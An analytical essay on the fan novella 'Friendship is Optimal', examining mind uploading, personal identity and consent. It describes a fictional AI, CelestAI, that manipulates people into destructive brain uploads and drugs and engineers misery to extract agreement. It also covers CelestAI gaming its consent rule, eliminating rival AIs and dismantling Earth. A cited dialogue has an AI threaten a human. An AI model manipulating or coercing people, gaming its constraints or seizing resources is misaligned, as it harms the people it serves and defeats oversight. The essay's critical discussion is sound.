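# Mind uploading and personal identity in Iceman's "Friendship is Optimal"

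## What happens to a person who emigrates to Equestria?

"Friendship is Optimal" is a science fiction novella that a writer using the name Iceman published online in November 2012. It is fan fiction for *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*, an animated series for girls that began in 2010 and also attracted many adult fans, who call themselves bronies. In the story, a superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human, persuades almost everyone on Earth to let it scan and destroy their brains. It then runs the scanned minds as ponies in a virtual version of Equestria, the cartoon's setting. The story's word for this is emigration. What happens to a person who emigrates depends partly on the plot and partly on what one thinks a person is.

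Iceman shared a draft on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the dangers of advanced AI, and readers there helped edit it. One reader, Steven_Bukal, liked how often characters leave a conversation with the AI in the state of mind it wanted. He thought the story could go further by having the AI adapt its manner to each human, and perhaps tell different people flatly contradictory things. He also suggested trying the draft on bronies who had never read LessWrong, since ordinary readers might wonder throughout the story why nobody just shuts the AI down.

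Iceman submitted the text to FIMFiction, an archive of *My Little Pony* fan fiction, on 13 November, and it began to appear the next day. Other authors have since written stories in the same setting, the Optimalverse, with Iceman's permission. One of the best known is "Caelum Est Conterrens" by Chatoyance. Iceman conceded in the comments under its opening chapters that readers had been right to complain that the AI talks to everyone in the same way.

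According to *Friendship is Optimal* on TV Tropes, a fan-written encyclopedia of storytelling devices, Iceman wrote the story partly to draw attention to AI safety. *MLP*, a long essay on the cartoon and its fans, reports that readers split about evenly over whether the story depicts a utopia or a horrifying dystopia. According to the essay, a typical reaction was that the story's world would be hell and still better than the present one.

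### From a licensed game to the end of humanity

Hasbro, the toy company that owns *My Little Pony*, hires Hofvarpnir Studios to make an online game for the show's unexpected adult fans. Hanna, who runs the studio, is one of the world's leading AI experts. Her team shut down an earlier game AI she had built, Loki, when it showed signs of wanting to take over the world. She fears that somebody else will soon build a badly designed AI that destroys humanity, so she uses the pony game to build a better one first.

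The result is CelestAI, whom Hanna models on Princess Celestia, the cartoon's ruler. CelestAI's only goal is to satisfy human values through friendship and ponies. "Values" covers whatever a person cares about, and CelestAI passes no moral judgement on it. She gives players peaceful company or monsters to fight, depending on what they want. She can satisfy values only through friendship and ponies, so she keeps correcting her own sentences to add the phrase. "Human" means whatever fits the definition in her programming, which matters a good deal near the end of the story.

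Hanna also gives CelestAI limits, and the consent rule governs everything about emigration. CelestAI may upload a person, or alter a mind she has already uploaded, only after that person has agreed in speech or writing, and she may not coerce anyone. The rule still allows persuasion, and she persuades well in every case in the story but one.

The game, *Equestria Online*, comes out in 2011 and is a huge success. CelestAI then invents a way to upload human brains, negotiates permission to offer it to the public, and receives customers at Equestria Experience centers. Many of the first to emigrate are terminally ill. Others follow, including people who did necessary but unrewarding jobs, and the world they leave behind works less and less well, until money no longer matters. Meanwhile, CelestAI removes her competition. She destroys an AI that was about to release an engineered plague to freeze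 every human face into something like a smile, deletes Hanna's research from every server she can find, and persuades programmers who understand it to emigrate.

Within a few decades, only one man who refuses to emigrate is left, and he dies on Earth. Soon afterwards, CelestAI begins to dismantle the planet and turn it into computing hardware, killing all remaining life on it. She then does the same to the rest of the solar system, the Milky Way, and other galaxies. In one of those galaxies, she finds a six-limbed species whose brains fit her definition of "human" and persuades its members to upload as well. She uses intelligent species that do not fit the definition as raw material.

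### How David becomes Light Sparks

The plot follows David's emigration most closely. He is a lonely man with no luck in dating, and he encounters CelestAI's work long before he thinks of leaving Earth.

David starts as a player. His character is a pony version of himself that copies his gestures and speech, and it is called "Unnamed Unicorn #14" until CelestAI names it. He meets Butterscotch, a painfully shy unicorn whom another pony is harassing, and suggests that she block the bully rather than put up with him or fight back. He agrees to be her friend, the first she has had, and the game adds two points to his kindness score. The friendship becomes a romance. CelestAI controls every character who is not a player, which many players do not know, so at this stage the pony David is falling for and the AI that wants him to emigrate are the same mind.

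CelestAI makes her case by playing on David's loneliness. She tells him that most attractive women at college chase a minority of "alpha bad boys", and that people have lied to him all his life by saying that girls want someone nice. Iceman does not endorse this theory, but David finds it convincing, and her appeal works whether or not it is true. She offers him a place where the theory would not apply and where Butterscotch is waiting. He agrees, which satisfies the consent rule.

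Emigration is destructive uploading, which copies a person's mind into a computer and destroys the original brain. Unlike a player of *Equestria Online*, who can stop playing, an emigrant has no living body to return to, so the move is permanent. Chatoyance's story describes the scan in detail. In David's case, the plot depends only on CelestAI gaining complete knowledge of his mind and on his human body being gone. She also adjusts every emigrant's mind to suit life as a pony.

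The pony who wakes is a unicorn named Light Sparks. He can walk at once, as though he had done it for years, and he knows the right social gestures. But he doesn't know how to use his horn and must learn magic from the beginning, almost certainly because David was the sort of person who would value learning it. Then he meets Butterscotch in person. They flirt nervously, go back to his room and cuddle, for which the system awards them an achievement badge.

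He lives in a shard, a separate version of Equestria that CelestAI arranges around one emigrant or a group of them. His shard has about twenty mares to every stallion. His apartment is high above the street, but he reaches it by a few steps and a level hallway, because space there need not obey ordinary geometry. He works on magical puzzles. The system awards him "bits", a score that buys nothing. He notices that one intellectual breakthrough earned him four times as many bits as a particularly good round of sex, and wonders whether he was really four times as happy. His old friend James, now a pony named Dark Roast, runs a coffee shop that connects to the shard only some of the time.

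Light Sparks does not age or fall ill. A pony who "dies" wakes up in hospital after some pain. CelestAI will let an emigrant die for good only if the emigrant asks and she is convinced that death would satisfy their values. She can also run a shard faster or slower by giving it more or less computing power, and by the end of the story every shard runs many times faster than the universe outside.

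It is safer to use "emigrant" for the uploaded mind that wakes in Equestria, and to leave open whether that mind is the person who went in for the scan. The word implies that they are the same person, since an emigrant leaves one place and arrives in another. TV Tropes makes the same assumption. It writes of "David/Light Sparks" throughout and describes how David "migrates to Equestria and becomes Light Sparks", as one would write about a man who moved abroad and changed his name, but neither the double name nor the metaphor is an argument that David survives the upload.

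People emigrate in very different circumstances. The terminally ill risk little, because the brain that the scan destroys would soon have died anyway. Rachel, a child whose mother abuses her, runs away from home to an Equestria Experience center and becomes Almond Tart, a young pegasus. Lars, a businessman motivated by money, emigrates much less willingly and becomes a pony named Hoppy Times. Hanna, who built the Celestia AI, becomes Princess Luna, Princess Celestia's sister in the cartoon.

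### Butterscotch and the ponies CelestAI makes

While David was only a player, Butterscotch had no mind of her own, and CelestAI controlled her like a puppet. When he emigrates and becomes Light Sparks, CelestAI gives Butterscotch her own neural net, a separate artificial mind, and in that sense she becomes real. She keeps most of the character's history, but CelestAI rewrites parts of it, including the constant bullying.

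This correction is significant because the couple met through the bullying. The memories that CelestAI leaves alone are also peculiar. Butterscotch presumably remembers her first conversation with David much as Light Sparks does, from her own side and as something that happened to her, yet no separate Butterscotch took part in it. If her memories feel like anyone else's, then a mind can sincerely remember a past it did not live through. This makes it hard for emigrants to tell by introspection whether they have survived. Light Sparks would think "I remember being David" if he were David, but he would also think it if CelestAI had built him an hour ago with David's memories.

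Butterscotch is one of a great many created ponies, minds that CelestAI makes from nothing to be companions for emigrants. They must make up most of the inhabitants of a shard like David's. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on ways the future might go wrong, presents them as the novella's answer to a real problem. Ordinary people living alongside a superintelligence might end up alone, because nobody would have a reason to prefer their company to that of something so much more interesting, so CelestAI makes each emigrant a circle of friends. The essay calls these friends "full people of comparable moral worth". According to TV Tropes, Iceman has likewise said that CelestAI gives created ponies the same value as humans.

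CelestAI values created ponies and emigrants equally, in that she works as hard to satisfy a created pony as to satisfy an emigrant. This is less reassuring than it may seem, because she also chose what the pony would want, and she chose it to suit the emigrant. An emigrant can take any pony in the shard as a partner, or as little more than a bed warmer, and the pony will happily agree because it was created with that disposition. *Friendship is Optimal* (2016), a blog post that shares the novella's title, calls the implications "really horrifying". It objects that CelestAI makes thinking beings as instruments for satisfying other thinking beings, without first asking whether the values she is serving are sane or decent. The objection seems right, even if every created pony is content. If anything, it depends on the ponies being people, since nobody would object to CelestAI making puppets.

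### One person or two

Whether David lives on as Light Sparks is a question about sameness, and "the same" is ambiguous. Two neighbours who say they drive the same car usually mean two cars of one model, while a married couple who say it may well mean a single car. Philosophers call the second kind of sameness numerical identity, which means being one and the same individual, as opposed to being exactly alike.

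Either relation can hold without the other. Two newly minted coins may match in every detail and still be two coins. A woman of sixty is numerically identical to the girl in her old school photograph, although hardly any of their features match. A thing can have any number of exact duplicates, but it is numerically identical only to itself. So if A is the same individual as B, and B is the same individual as C, then A and C are the same individual, however little they resemble each other.

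Light Sparks has hooves and a horn, knows how to move a body that David never had, and has a mind that CelestAI has altered. These differences don't show that he is somebody else, because people can change greatly and remain themselves. But even if CelestAI had changed nothing, and his mind matched the scanned one in every memory and habit, that would not show that David had survived, because a perfect duplicate would match too. Deciding whether Light Sparks is David therefore requires a theory of what makes a person at one time the same individual as a person at another, and can't be done just by examining or interviewing him.

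Readers of the novella noticed the gap early. The 2016 blog post carefully describes most humans in the story as continuing to exist as "minds recognizably descended from their previous iterations". Descent is a looser relation than identity, since a daughter descends from her mother but is not her mother. The post also mocks, in passing, commenters under the story who held that a person's identity needs some kind of continuity that the scan breaks, but it gives no argument against their view.

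The problem does not depend on whether anyone could build a machine like CelestAI, and in a November 2023 post Iceman withdrew the story as a forecast of how AI works. In LessWrong comments collected as *All of iceman's Comments + Replies*, Iceman argues that earlier theorists expected AI to be a self-improving system with an explicit goal, like CelestAI, but that deep learning, the method behind current AI, does not seem to produce runaway self-improvement. One commenter objected that nobody should expect to see it until AI systems can develop their own software without close help from a skilled programmer.

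## Does a person survive having their brain scanned and destroyed?

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers splits this into two questions: will the upload be conscious, and if so, will it be the person whose brain was scanned?

Iceman more or less settles whether uploaded people are conscious in the novella by telling readers what Light Sparks privately thinks. Outside fiction, the question is open. Some philosophers hold that only living things can be conscious, in which case a real emigration would produce a pony that isn't conscious. Chalmers thinks that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of. He imagines replacing a brain neuron by neuron with silicon parts that behave in exactly the same way, so the person talks and acts as before. If consciousness disappeared, it would either vanish all at once when a single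 tiny part was replaced, or fade while the person sincerely insisted that nothing was different. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe and concludes that the person would stay conscious. He assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does.

A conscious emigrant could still be only a perfect duplicate of the person who was scanned. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If somebody kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead, though the twin might be some consolation. Most theorists therefore look for a connection between the earlier person and the later one, but they disagree about what it is.

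### What David might be

David may be a living animal, or the brain inside it. If so, he dies during the scan, and Light Sparks is a new person who has David's memories and sincerely but falsely believes that David's past is his own. This biological view handles the twin easily, since there are two bodies and only one of them is Chalmers. It also makes emigration less attractive for the terminally ill than it looks, because although they have little to lose, they gain nothing for themselves and only leave a successor.

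Other philosophers think that a person survives through psychological continuity. A woman of sixty may remember nothing of being six, but she remembers being forty, at forty she remembered being twenty, and so on back to six. Light Sparks has David's memories and his feelings for Butterscotch because the scan recorded them from David. On this view, David survives and wakes up as the unicorn Light Sparks. Chalmers's twin is not Chalmers, because the twin's memories do not come from Chalmers's life.

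The pattern view does not require a chain linking the earlier mind to the later one. If CelestAI lost David's scan and later, by a fluke, generated a mind exactly like his, David would be alive on the pattern view, while a believer in psychological continuity could call the new pony a stranger who happened to resemble him. The two views agree about an ordinary emigrant. But the pattern view has more trouble with the twin, because a strict version of it implies that Chalmers lives on in his twin after the murder.

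The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in survival. Suppose surgeons divide a man's brain and put the halves into two bodies, and both halves work well. The two resulting people have equal claims to be him. They can't both be him, because they would then be the same person. Yet it would be strange to say that he had died, since he would have survived if only one half had worked, and the success of the other half can hardly change that. Parfit concluded that people should care about psychological connection, which he called relation R and which can link one person to two later ones. Light Sparks stands in relation R to David, so on Parfit's account David gets what he should want from survival, and it matters little whether the pony is "really" him.

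Philosophers disagree about all of this. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 17% a biological one, and 12% a "further fact" view, on which identity is something over and above both body and psychology. The survey had no question about uploading, but it had one about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. On that question, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Even among those with a psychological view, the theory most favourable to David's survival, 22% thought that the traveller dies. Emigration is a harder case for survival than teletransportation, because it replaces the brain with a program rather than another living brain.

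### Copying Dave and replacing Dave

Chalmers has no settled view of his own, and he sets two arguments against each other. Both concern a man called Dave.

The argument against survival starts with a scan that uploads Dave without destroying his brain. BioDave, who has the original brain and body, gets up and goes home, while DigiDave runs on a computer. It is natural to think that BioDave, who keeps the house and the friends, is Dave and that DigiDave is a copy. A scan that destroyed the brain would have produced the same DigiDave in the same way. If DigiDave was not Dave while the brain was alive, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could make him Dave. The argument concludes that Dave does not survive destructive uploading.

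One reply is that destroying the brain does make a difference. On a closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later candidate is most closely related to them, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave doesn't survive. But this makes DigiDave's identity depend on what happens to a body in another room. If CelestAI's scanner had failed to destroy David's brain, Light Sparks would not have been David, even though all his thoughts would have been the same.

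Optimists face a problem if they instead insist that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. BioDave has at least as good a claim, and if both are Dave, then they are the same person, although they may by now be thinking and feeling quite different things. Chalmers thinks the optimist does better to follow Parfit's treatment of the divided brain and say that Dave survives as both, although he is strictly identical to neither.

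The argument for survival starts with a case in which surgeons replace Dave's brain gradually. Each month, they swap 1% of it for silicon circuits that do the same job, until after 100 months no biological brain is left. After the first month, the patient is surely still Dave. The second month changes only another 1%, so he survives that too, and so on to the end. Anyone who denies this seems committed to a step at which Dave died. If the surgeons work in smaller steps, that step might be the loss of a single neuron, and people survive losing neurons all the time. If survival instead comes in degrees, so that Dave dies a little each month, then the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain might be gradually killing everyone too.

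Chalmers then argues that if Dave survives a replacement that takes years, he should survive one that takes hours, particularly if his stream of consciousness is unbroken. The same goes for minutes, and probably for seconds. The limiting case is replacing the whole brain at once, which is instant destructive uploading.

Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is to reject that last step. During a gradual replacement, each new part joins a working brain and takes over from the part before it, and perhaps Dave survives because of these intermediate stages. An instant upload has none. Similarly, a ship whose crew replaces its planks one at a time remains the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. Chalmers is wary of relying on this comparison, because the question about ships may be only about words, while the question about people seems to go deeper.

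The two arguments reach opposite conclusions, so at least one of them fails. Chalmers leans towards optimism, but he would still hesitate before a destructive upload and is reasonably confident only about gradual uploading. The procedure therefore matters a great deal to someone thinking of emigrating. An AI that can read every neuron in a brain could presumably replace them one at a time while the person stayed awake, and it would be sensible for anyone worried about surviving to ask for that.

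### Hayworth's case for the restored brain

In *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010), the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth is much less sympathetic to hesitation about uploading. He starts from an operation that surgeons already perform on aneurysms deep in the brain. They cool the patient to about 10°C, a temperature at which neurons stop signalling altogether, and stop the heart for up to an hour. Hundreds of people have gone on to live normal lives after being warmed up again. Hayworth imagines a man who refuses the operation because he believes his self consists in ongoing brain activity and could not return once that activity stopped. The man dies of the aneurysm, and his son later decides that bad philosophy was the real cause of death.

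Hayworth then describes an upload in 2110. Technicians anaesthetise a woman and pump chemicals through her blood vessels that fix every protein and fat molecule in place. They replace the water in her brain with plastic resin, harden it in an oven, cut the block into strips a tenth of a millimetre thick, and scan the strips with electron microscopes while an ion beam burns them away five nanometres at a time. This process destroys the brain but produces a complete map of it. A computer turns the map into a simulation, starts it in the state of someone coming round from the aneurysm operation, and connects it to a robot body. She wakes up groggy and goes home to her family.

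Hayworth believes that the woman who goes home is the woman who came in, and he distinguishes two selves to support this. The "POVself" is whatever a person is experiencing at the moment. The "MEMself" is the huge store of memories, skills and habits of perception in the wiring of the brain. People tend to identify with the POVself, but it contains very little, and most of that is not distinctive. Two people looking the same way from the same corner of a room have nearly the same experience. Large parts of a person can also go missing without the POVself registering it. Hayworth points out that if he had a stroke while hiking alone and lost the ability to understand speech, he might not find out until his wife talked to him at home. The MEMself makes him Ken and not his friend John, and an upload copies it.

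The operation refutes the view that a person ends when brain activity stops, but not the biological view. The patient's brain stays cold and intact throughout, without being sliced into strips, and the same brain starts up again. As for the two selves, Hayworth shows what makes Ken different from other people, but not what makes him one particular individual, since Chalmers's twin has a MEMself identical to Chalmers's and is still someone else.

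Hayworth tries to meet this sort of worry with a thought experiment about a man named John. Before going through a perfect copying machine, John agrees that it makes no difference which of the two resulting Johns a researcher pokes with a pin. Afterwards, John A dreads being poked, and John B is visibly relieved when the researcher picks John A. Hayworth takes this as proof that people are illogical about the self. In his view, the two Johns are physically alike, so John A has no basis for caring more about his own arm, and does so only because evolution built him to protect the body he is in. But John's attitudes seem consistent. Before the copying, he has equal reason to expect to become either man, whereas afterwards only John A is going to feel the pin.

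Hayworth concedes that science can establish facts but not values, and that each person must decide what to count as their "true self". If so, someone who declines an upload because they identify with their living brain has not made a scientific mistake.

### B and the copy who wants his atoms

"A tentative dialogue with a Friendly-boxed-super-AGI on brain uploads" is a comic treatment of the problem by LessWrong user Ramiro P., written after people asked why anyone would call the world of "Friendship is Optimal" dystopian. GreaterWrong, another site for reading LessWrong, dates it to 12 May 2022. Ramiro P. intended the dialogue's AI to be safer than CelestAI. It does not lie, obeys explicit commands, and can't touch B, the human character, without his permission.

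The AI offers to upload B to paradise by a process that will destroy his brain. B refuses, partly because he isn't certain that the upload will be him. So the AI scans him without harming him and comes back a week later. His copy is already living in the simulation, and B, watching on a screen, is pleased and a little envious. The AI reassures him that the copy is him, "just in another point in spacetime." Then it says it will kill him and use his atoms to improve the simulation. What B would consume in an ordinary lifetime could give the copy eons of wonderful life, and the copy is begging him to agree. B, who earlier in the conversation called the copy "he / me", asks why he should have to die for "this guy". The AI needs his permission, so it turns to threats and ends by predicting that his copies will suffer unless he gives in.

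B is in BioDave's position, except that he is about to be killed. Hayworth would presumably tell him that he is making John A's mistake, but B has a good objection under almost any theory of personal identity. He has lived for a week since the scan, and the copy has none of that week's memories, so strictly speaking it continues the B of last week, not the man now arguing with the AI. Even someone who thinks a person is a pattern should accept that this week's pattern exists only in B's brain. An optimist could answer that losing a week is amnesia, not death, and that people recover from worse. But B, who is still alive to object, doesn't feel like a man who is about to forget a week.

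CelestAI never has this conversation, because her scan leaves nobody behind to have it with. Suppose B's AI kills him after a day instead of a week, then after a minute, and finally at the instant the scan finishes. B then has no time to build a separate life or to look at a screen and change his mind. That matters, since killing a man who is pleading to live is a wrong that emigration avoids. But the copy is no more closely connected to the B who sat down for the scan than it was before. If B dies when the AI waits a minute, it is hard to believe that he survives when it doesn't wait.

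Destroying the original, then, mostly hides the problem of survival, both from the emigrant and from everyone else. By the later part of the novella, enormous numbers of happy ponies remember being human, and no original has complained. Both facts would hold whether the originals had survived or died, so neither is evidence that emigrants survive. Emigrants can't find out by looking inward either. When Lavender Rhapsody asks in Chatoyance's story whether she is still herself, she can't answer from her memories.

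The dialogue does not prove that emigrants die. A closest-continuer theorist can say that B's survival does depend on whether his old body still exists, and a follower of Parfit can say that he gets what matters either way. In the comments, Ramiro P. concluded instead that B's preferences conflict. Past B signed up and simulated B wants the resources, and the AI gives their wishes more weight than those of the B in front of it. One of Ramiro P.'s friends happily accepted the result and said that living on in the flesh after an upload would waste resources.

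### "Going to sleep and never waking up"

In *All of bokov's Comments + Replies*, the commenter bokov liked the dialogue for making vivid what had always seemed obvious, that uploading leaves you with your problems and creates another instance of you who doesn't have them. bokov also called destructive uploads "murder and/or suicide". Algon asked why, arguing that one copy stops and another starts with the same memories and sense of continuity, which is like going to sleep and waking up. Algon thought *non*destructive uploading was the kind that might plausibly involve murder, presumably because someone might then get rid of the original. bokov replied that a destructive upload would be like going to sleep and never waking up, because there is no soul to transfer and somebody else would have the later experiences.

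Shamash tried to settle the question with a thought experiment. In it, you learn that you are in a simulation that deletes you every midnight and instantly replaces you with a copy. You decide that your copy will have to deal with the consequences, and binge on alcohol and sugar. The next day you wake up feeling terrible, exactly as you would have before any of this started. Are you the same person? Most people who imagine waking up will want to say yes. But the person who wakes up would feel like the same person even if bokov is right, and the original, who might have known better, would no longer exist. The case works better as a test of what people care about. Someone who really believed that a stranger would get the hangover should find the binge tempting, but few people would drink without worrying about the next day.

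The commenter green_leaf defended the pattern view, arguing that consciousness *is* the pattern as something processes it, so once the pattern is running on the computer there is nothing left to transfer. This answers bokov only if the pattern view is true, which is the point in dispute. bokov said that synchronizing the two minds would address the problem and wondered why it gets so much less attention than uploading. If B and his copy shared their memories, B would have some claim to the copy's life as well as his own.

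Alistair Young, who writes a science fiction setting called the Eldraeverse, has no sympathy for bokov's side. Young wrote the 2016 blog post that mocks believers in "continuity identity", the theory that a person lasts only as long as their consciousness continues, and dismissed their comments as "wibbling". According to *Some identity questions from Specialist290*, on the setting's forum, Young's advanced societies regard this theory with contempt, citing things like sleep and comas. They prefer a pattern theory named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which "I" means "the equivalence class of all sufficiently 'me'-like processes."

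Sleep is a fair objection to the view that consciousness must never lapse. But like Hayworth's operation, it doesn't answer a reader who thinks that the *brain* has to continue, because a sleeper's brain survives the night. That reader can still consistently refuse to emigrate. The argument also depends on what "sufficiently" means. If B and his week-old copy are alike enough to count as one person, the AI may kill B and nobody has died; otherwise, Young's societies need to say how many days it takes for the two to become different people.

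Another commenter, Noosphere89, thought that the idea of a single continuous self exists only because of the limits of biology, and that uploading was probably what humanity should aim for, given how much worse the alternatives with advanced AI could be. bokov answered that "Dead is dead", even if enough smart people convince themselves otherwise. But a person can agree with bokov and still want to be uploaded. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread about *Merging with AI would be suicide for the human mind*, an excerpt from a book by the philosopher Susan Schneider, one reader did not want to die but thought that being dead while an AI simulated their memories and personality was the second-best outcome. A terminally ill customer at an Equestria Experience center could reason the same way and emigrate without expecting to wake up.

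## What may CelestAI change in a mind, and what counts as consent?

CelestAI alters every emigrant's mind during the upload and will alter it much further if the emigrant later asks. Someone who says yes at an Equestria Experience center may not know about either kind of change.

### What comes with the pony body

Light Sparks woke up with ready-made movement and manners. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI also makes emigrants find ponies physically attractive. She has removed bodily functions that people find tedious. Pregnancy is painless, lasts three months, and happens only to those who want it. She kept eating and sex because many people enjoy them, but would remove those too for anyone who really wanted it.

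Somebody who agrees to emigrate has agreed to become a pony, and it seems reasonable to say that this covers being able to walk on four legs. A patient who consents to a knee operation has likewise consented to the stitches, even if the surgeon never mentioned them. Without the new skill, an emigrant would wake up unable to use their legs and would ask for help almost immediately. The social gestures are not much more worrying, since people who move abroad pick up the local ones anyway.

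The change to attraction is harder to defend because it alters what a person wants. A man who agrees to live among ponies hasn't obviously agreed to desire them, and he might have walked out if CelestAI had told him this plainly. She also benefits from the change, because created ponies are a large part of what she offers lonely people, and they would have little appeal to someone who saw them only as livestock. She could reply that it would be cruel to leave emigrants with desires that nobody in Equestria could meet, but that is a reason to tell people beforehand, which would take one sentence. For David the change may have been small, since he fell for Butterscotch while he was still human.

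CelestAI does seem to count changing a mind as a drawback. Her Equestria differs from the cartoon in several places, sometimes for practical reasons and sometimes because a small change to the world avoids a bigger change to the people in it. Ponies there are vegetarian, which would be hard on anyone who loves bacon. She could remove the taste for meat, but instead she grows plants that taste like it. By the same reasoning, she ought to let people stay human if they prefer, but she can't because Hanna built ponies into CelestAI's goal.

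Some readers on LessWrong have pretended to disagree. Iceman wrote a deadpan comment arguing that a real AI is more likely to turn out like CelestAI than like the paperclip maximizer, a well-known hypothetical AI that cares only about making paperclips, because people discuss *My Little Pony* online more than paperclips. The joke seems to be that AI systems learn from text on the internet, so anyone who would like a CelestAI should write more of it. Someone replied in the same style that friendship and ponies were never her true objective and that humans in her care could remain human, citing *Equestria Girls*, spin-off films with human characters, as proof that humans belong in the setting. Another commenter answered with an apparently invented interview in which the cartoon's creator, Lauren Faust, disowns the human characters, and someone called this hate speech.

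In the novella, everyone who uploads becomes a pony, which is a problem for people who care about having hands or keeping their own face. CelestAI cannot satisfy that wish, so she must either leave it unsatisfied or get their consent to remove it.

### Hoppy Times has a terrible month

Lars, who works on the business side of Hofvarpnir, seems as poor a candidate for ponyhood as anyone in the novella. He thinks Equestria is too girly, and he is very critical of the deal CelestAI negotiates to offer uploading to the public. He goes along with it because it will make a lot of money and he can take credit for the idea. When the money becomes worthless, he complains that he never got to spend it on making himself happy.

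CelestAI manoeuvres Lars into visiting an Equestria Experience center to talk to her. She calls him Hoppy Times, her pony name for him, and he gets so angry that smoke literally comes out of his ears. At a center she serves him a virtual beer. One makes him drunk, and the story suggests that she has injected a lot of alcohol into his real bloodstream to make him easier to manipulate. Lars objects that arranging events until a person uploads amounts to forcing them. She answers that this isn't coercion as her programming defines it.

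He agrees to emigrate, becomes Hoppy Times, and has a miserable first month. Eventually he asks CelestAI to change his brain so that he enjoys being a pony, and she does. He learns that she could have done this from the start, and that he would have refused if he had known. He demands to know why she didn't set things up so that he would decide he wanted to be modified, and she stares at him until he realises that she did.

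Oddly, emigrants become attracted to ponies automatically, while Lars had to ask before he could enjoy being one. Perhaps CelestAI takes agreement to emigrate to cover whatever a pony needs to get by, and treats enjoying being a pony as an extra. But she also had a practical reason to keep quiet, because Lars would have said no.

### Whether Lars agreed

If saying the words is enough, Lars agreed twice, once to the upload and once to the alteration. CelestAI doesn't have to meet any stricter standard of informed consent. The consent requirement still prevents her from scanning people in their sleep, but a person can meet it by repeating the right words, even if they don't understand what will follow or aren't in a fit state to decide.

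A hospital would expect more than that, and CelestAI falls far short of that standard when she gets Lars's consent to the upload. Most legal systems would reject consent from a man whom the other party had secretly made drunk. Lars also lacked information that mattered to his decision. CelestAI can tell Hofvarpnir's employees only what she believes to be true, but she chooses which truths to tell and how to tell them. Lars might have learned a great deal if he had been sober and had asked good questions.

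His agreement to the alteration is better informed, because by then he has been a pony for a month and understands what the change is for. But he agrees under pressure. He can't return to his human body, and only CelestAI, who arranged his misery, can end it. She applies this pressure without lying to him or using physical force.

Lars's wishes before any of this began also matter. He wanted money, a good time and nothing to do with ponies, so by that standard CelestAI fails again, at least on the surface. But according to TV Tropes, she can make such a change only if the person wants it "at their fundamental level" as well as saying so. Perhaps Lars did, since he had always wanted pleasure and his contempt for ponies was stopping him from getting any. Removing the contempt and keeping his fondness for beer arguably serves the man he already was. However, CelestAI decides which of his wishes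 are fundamental, and nobody can check her judgment, so she might dismiss any wish that gets in her way as superficial.

Two readers on LessWrong argued about how far CelestAI could go in changing someone like Lars. One thought that if a person liked his life, and liked being someone who liked it, she should not change him. She could fairly offer him new facts or point out that two of his wishes conflict, but not hum a tune that happened to scramble one of his preferences. The other replied that nobody's wishes are consistent enough for this to protect them. A sufficiently clever persuader can work on the inconsistencies one at a time and reach the same result, so banning the tune would achieve very little. This reader wanted CelestAI to change Lars further. After the alteration he spends most of his time drunk or having sex, in a shard with nearly a hundred mares to every stallion, and the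 reader thought a life of satisfying one's instincts was barely human.

Lars's bad month is hard to place on either side of that argument. CelestAI let him find out what being a pony was like, which is how people usually discover that they hate a job or a city. She didn't argue him into wanting the alteration, and she didn't change his dislike of being a pony until he asked. Her approach is suspicious because she chose the experience to produce that request, and she knew his mind well enough to be confident that it would.

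Hoppy Times now seems to be having a wonderful time, but his approval is weak evidence that the change was good for him, because CelestAI altered the feelings he would judge it with. She could argue that no one is in a better position to judge, but he would approve whether the change was good for him or not. His approval does have some value as evidence, since it shows that the alteration worked and that he isn't secretly miserable.

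People trust similar testimony in ordinary life. Someone whose depression lifts on medication is usually glad to have taken it, and it would be insulting to dismiss that gladness as just an effect of the drug. But that person normally wanted to get better beforehand, and the doctor didn't cause the depression in order to sell the cure. Lars also wanted relief by the end of his month, but CelestAI had planned his misery.

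Hoppy Times's complaints during that month may be better evidence about Equestria than his later happiness. They show that someone can hate the place even after the changes every emigrant receives. So if Light Sparks never asked for anything further, his contentment is better evidence than Hoppy Times's, even though CelestAI has adjusted whom Light Sparks finds attractive.

If Steven_Bukal is right that people probably leave a conversation with a superintelligence in the state of mind it wants, then CelestAI can produce carefully considered agreement even if she is required to keep people sober and tell them everything relevant, though it might take her a little longer. Steven_Bukal also suspected that by the time anyone notices a superintelligence doing something they want to stop, it is probably far too late. TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, a page of readers' subjective reactions,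 cites Lars as evidence that she could arrange events so that almost anyone would agree, however reluctant.

Alistair Young, whose fictional societies have a godlike AI, wrote that it would happily satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies, but with "rather tighter consent rules" and some ethical constraints. Tighter rules about the moment of agreement would have kept beer out of Lars's decision. To protect him from what happened in the month before, the rules would also have to limit what CelestAI may do to someone's life before she asks for consent. Such a limit would be difficult to write, because by the later part of the novella she influences nearly everything that happens to anyone.

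### Saying no, and asking to die

CelestAI spares the Earth as long as the last man on it keeps refusing to upload, so refusal does count. But refusing gets harder every year as society declines. Ramiro P. called this a "race to the bottom". Each departure gives the remaining people another reason to leave, so CelestAI doesn't need to threaten anybody.

Some people fight back, but they don't slow CelestAI down much. A furious restaurant owner at an Equestria Experience center smashes a statue of Pinkie Pie, one of the cartoon's heroines, with a frying pan, then threatens Lars with the pan. In Afghanistan, terrorists attempt suicide bombings against the centers.

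In Defoloce's *Always Say No*, another story in the Optimalverse, civilization has all but collapsed, according to TV Tropes. CelestAI enlists Greg, a former US Army soldier who refuses to upload, to reach people who are now willing but can't get to a center. He helps them emigrate while she keeps trying to persuade him to do the same. Although Iceman didn't write this story, it fits the consent rule well, because CelestAI can't upload Greg without his agreement but can still put him to work in the meantime.

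The only way to leave Equestria is to die, and CelestAI is much stricter about allowing that than about letting people in. A drunk man can emigrate by saying yes, but an emigrant who asks to die must also convince her. Her caution about death is sensible, since it is permanent and despair often passes. But the scan destroys a brain just as permanently, and she isn't similarly careful about that. Both policies tend to keep minds where she can go on satisfying them.

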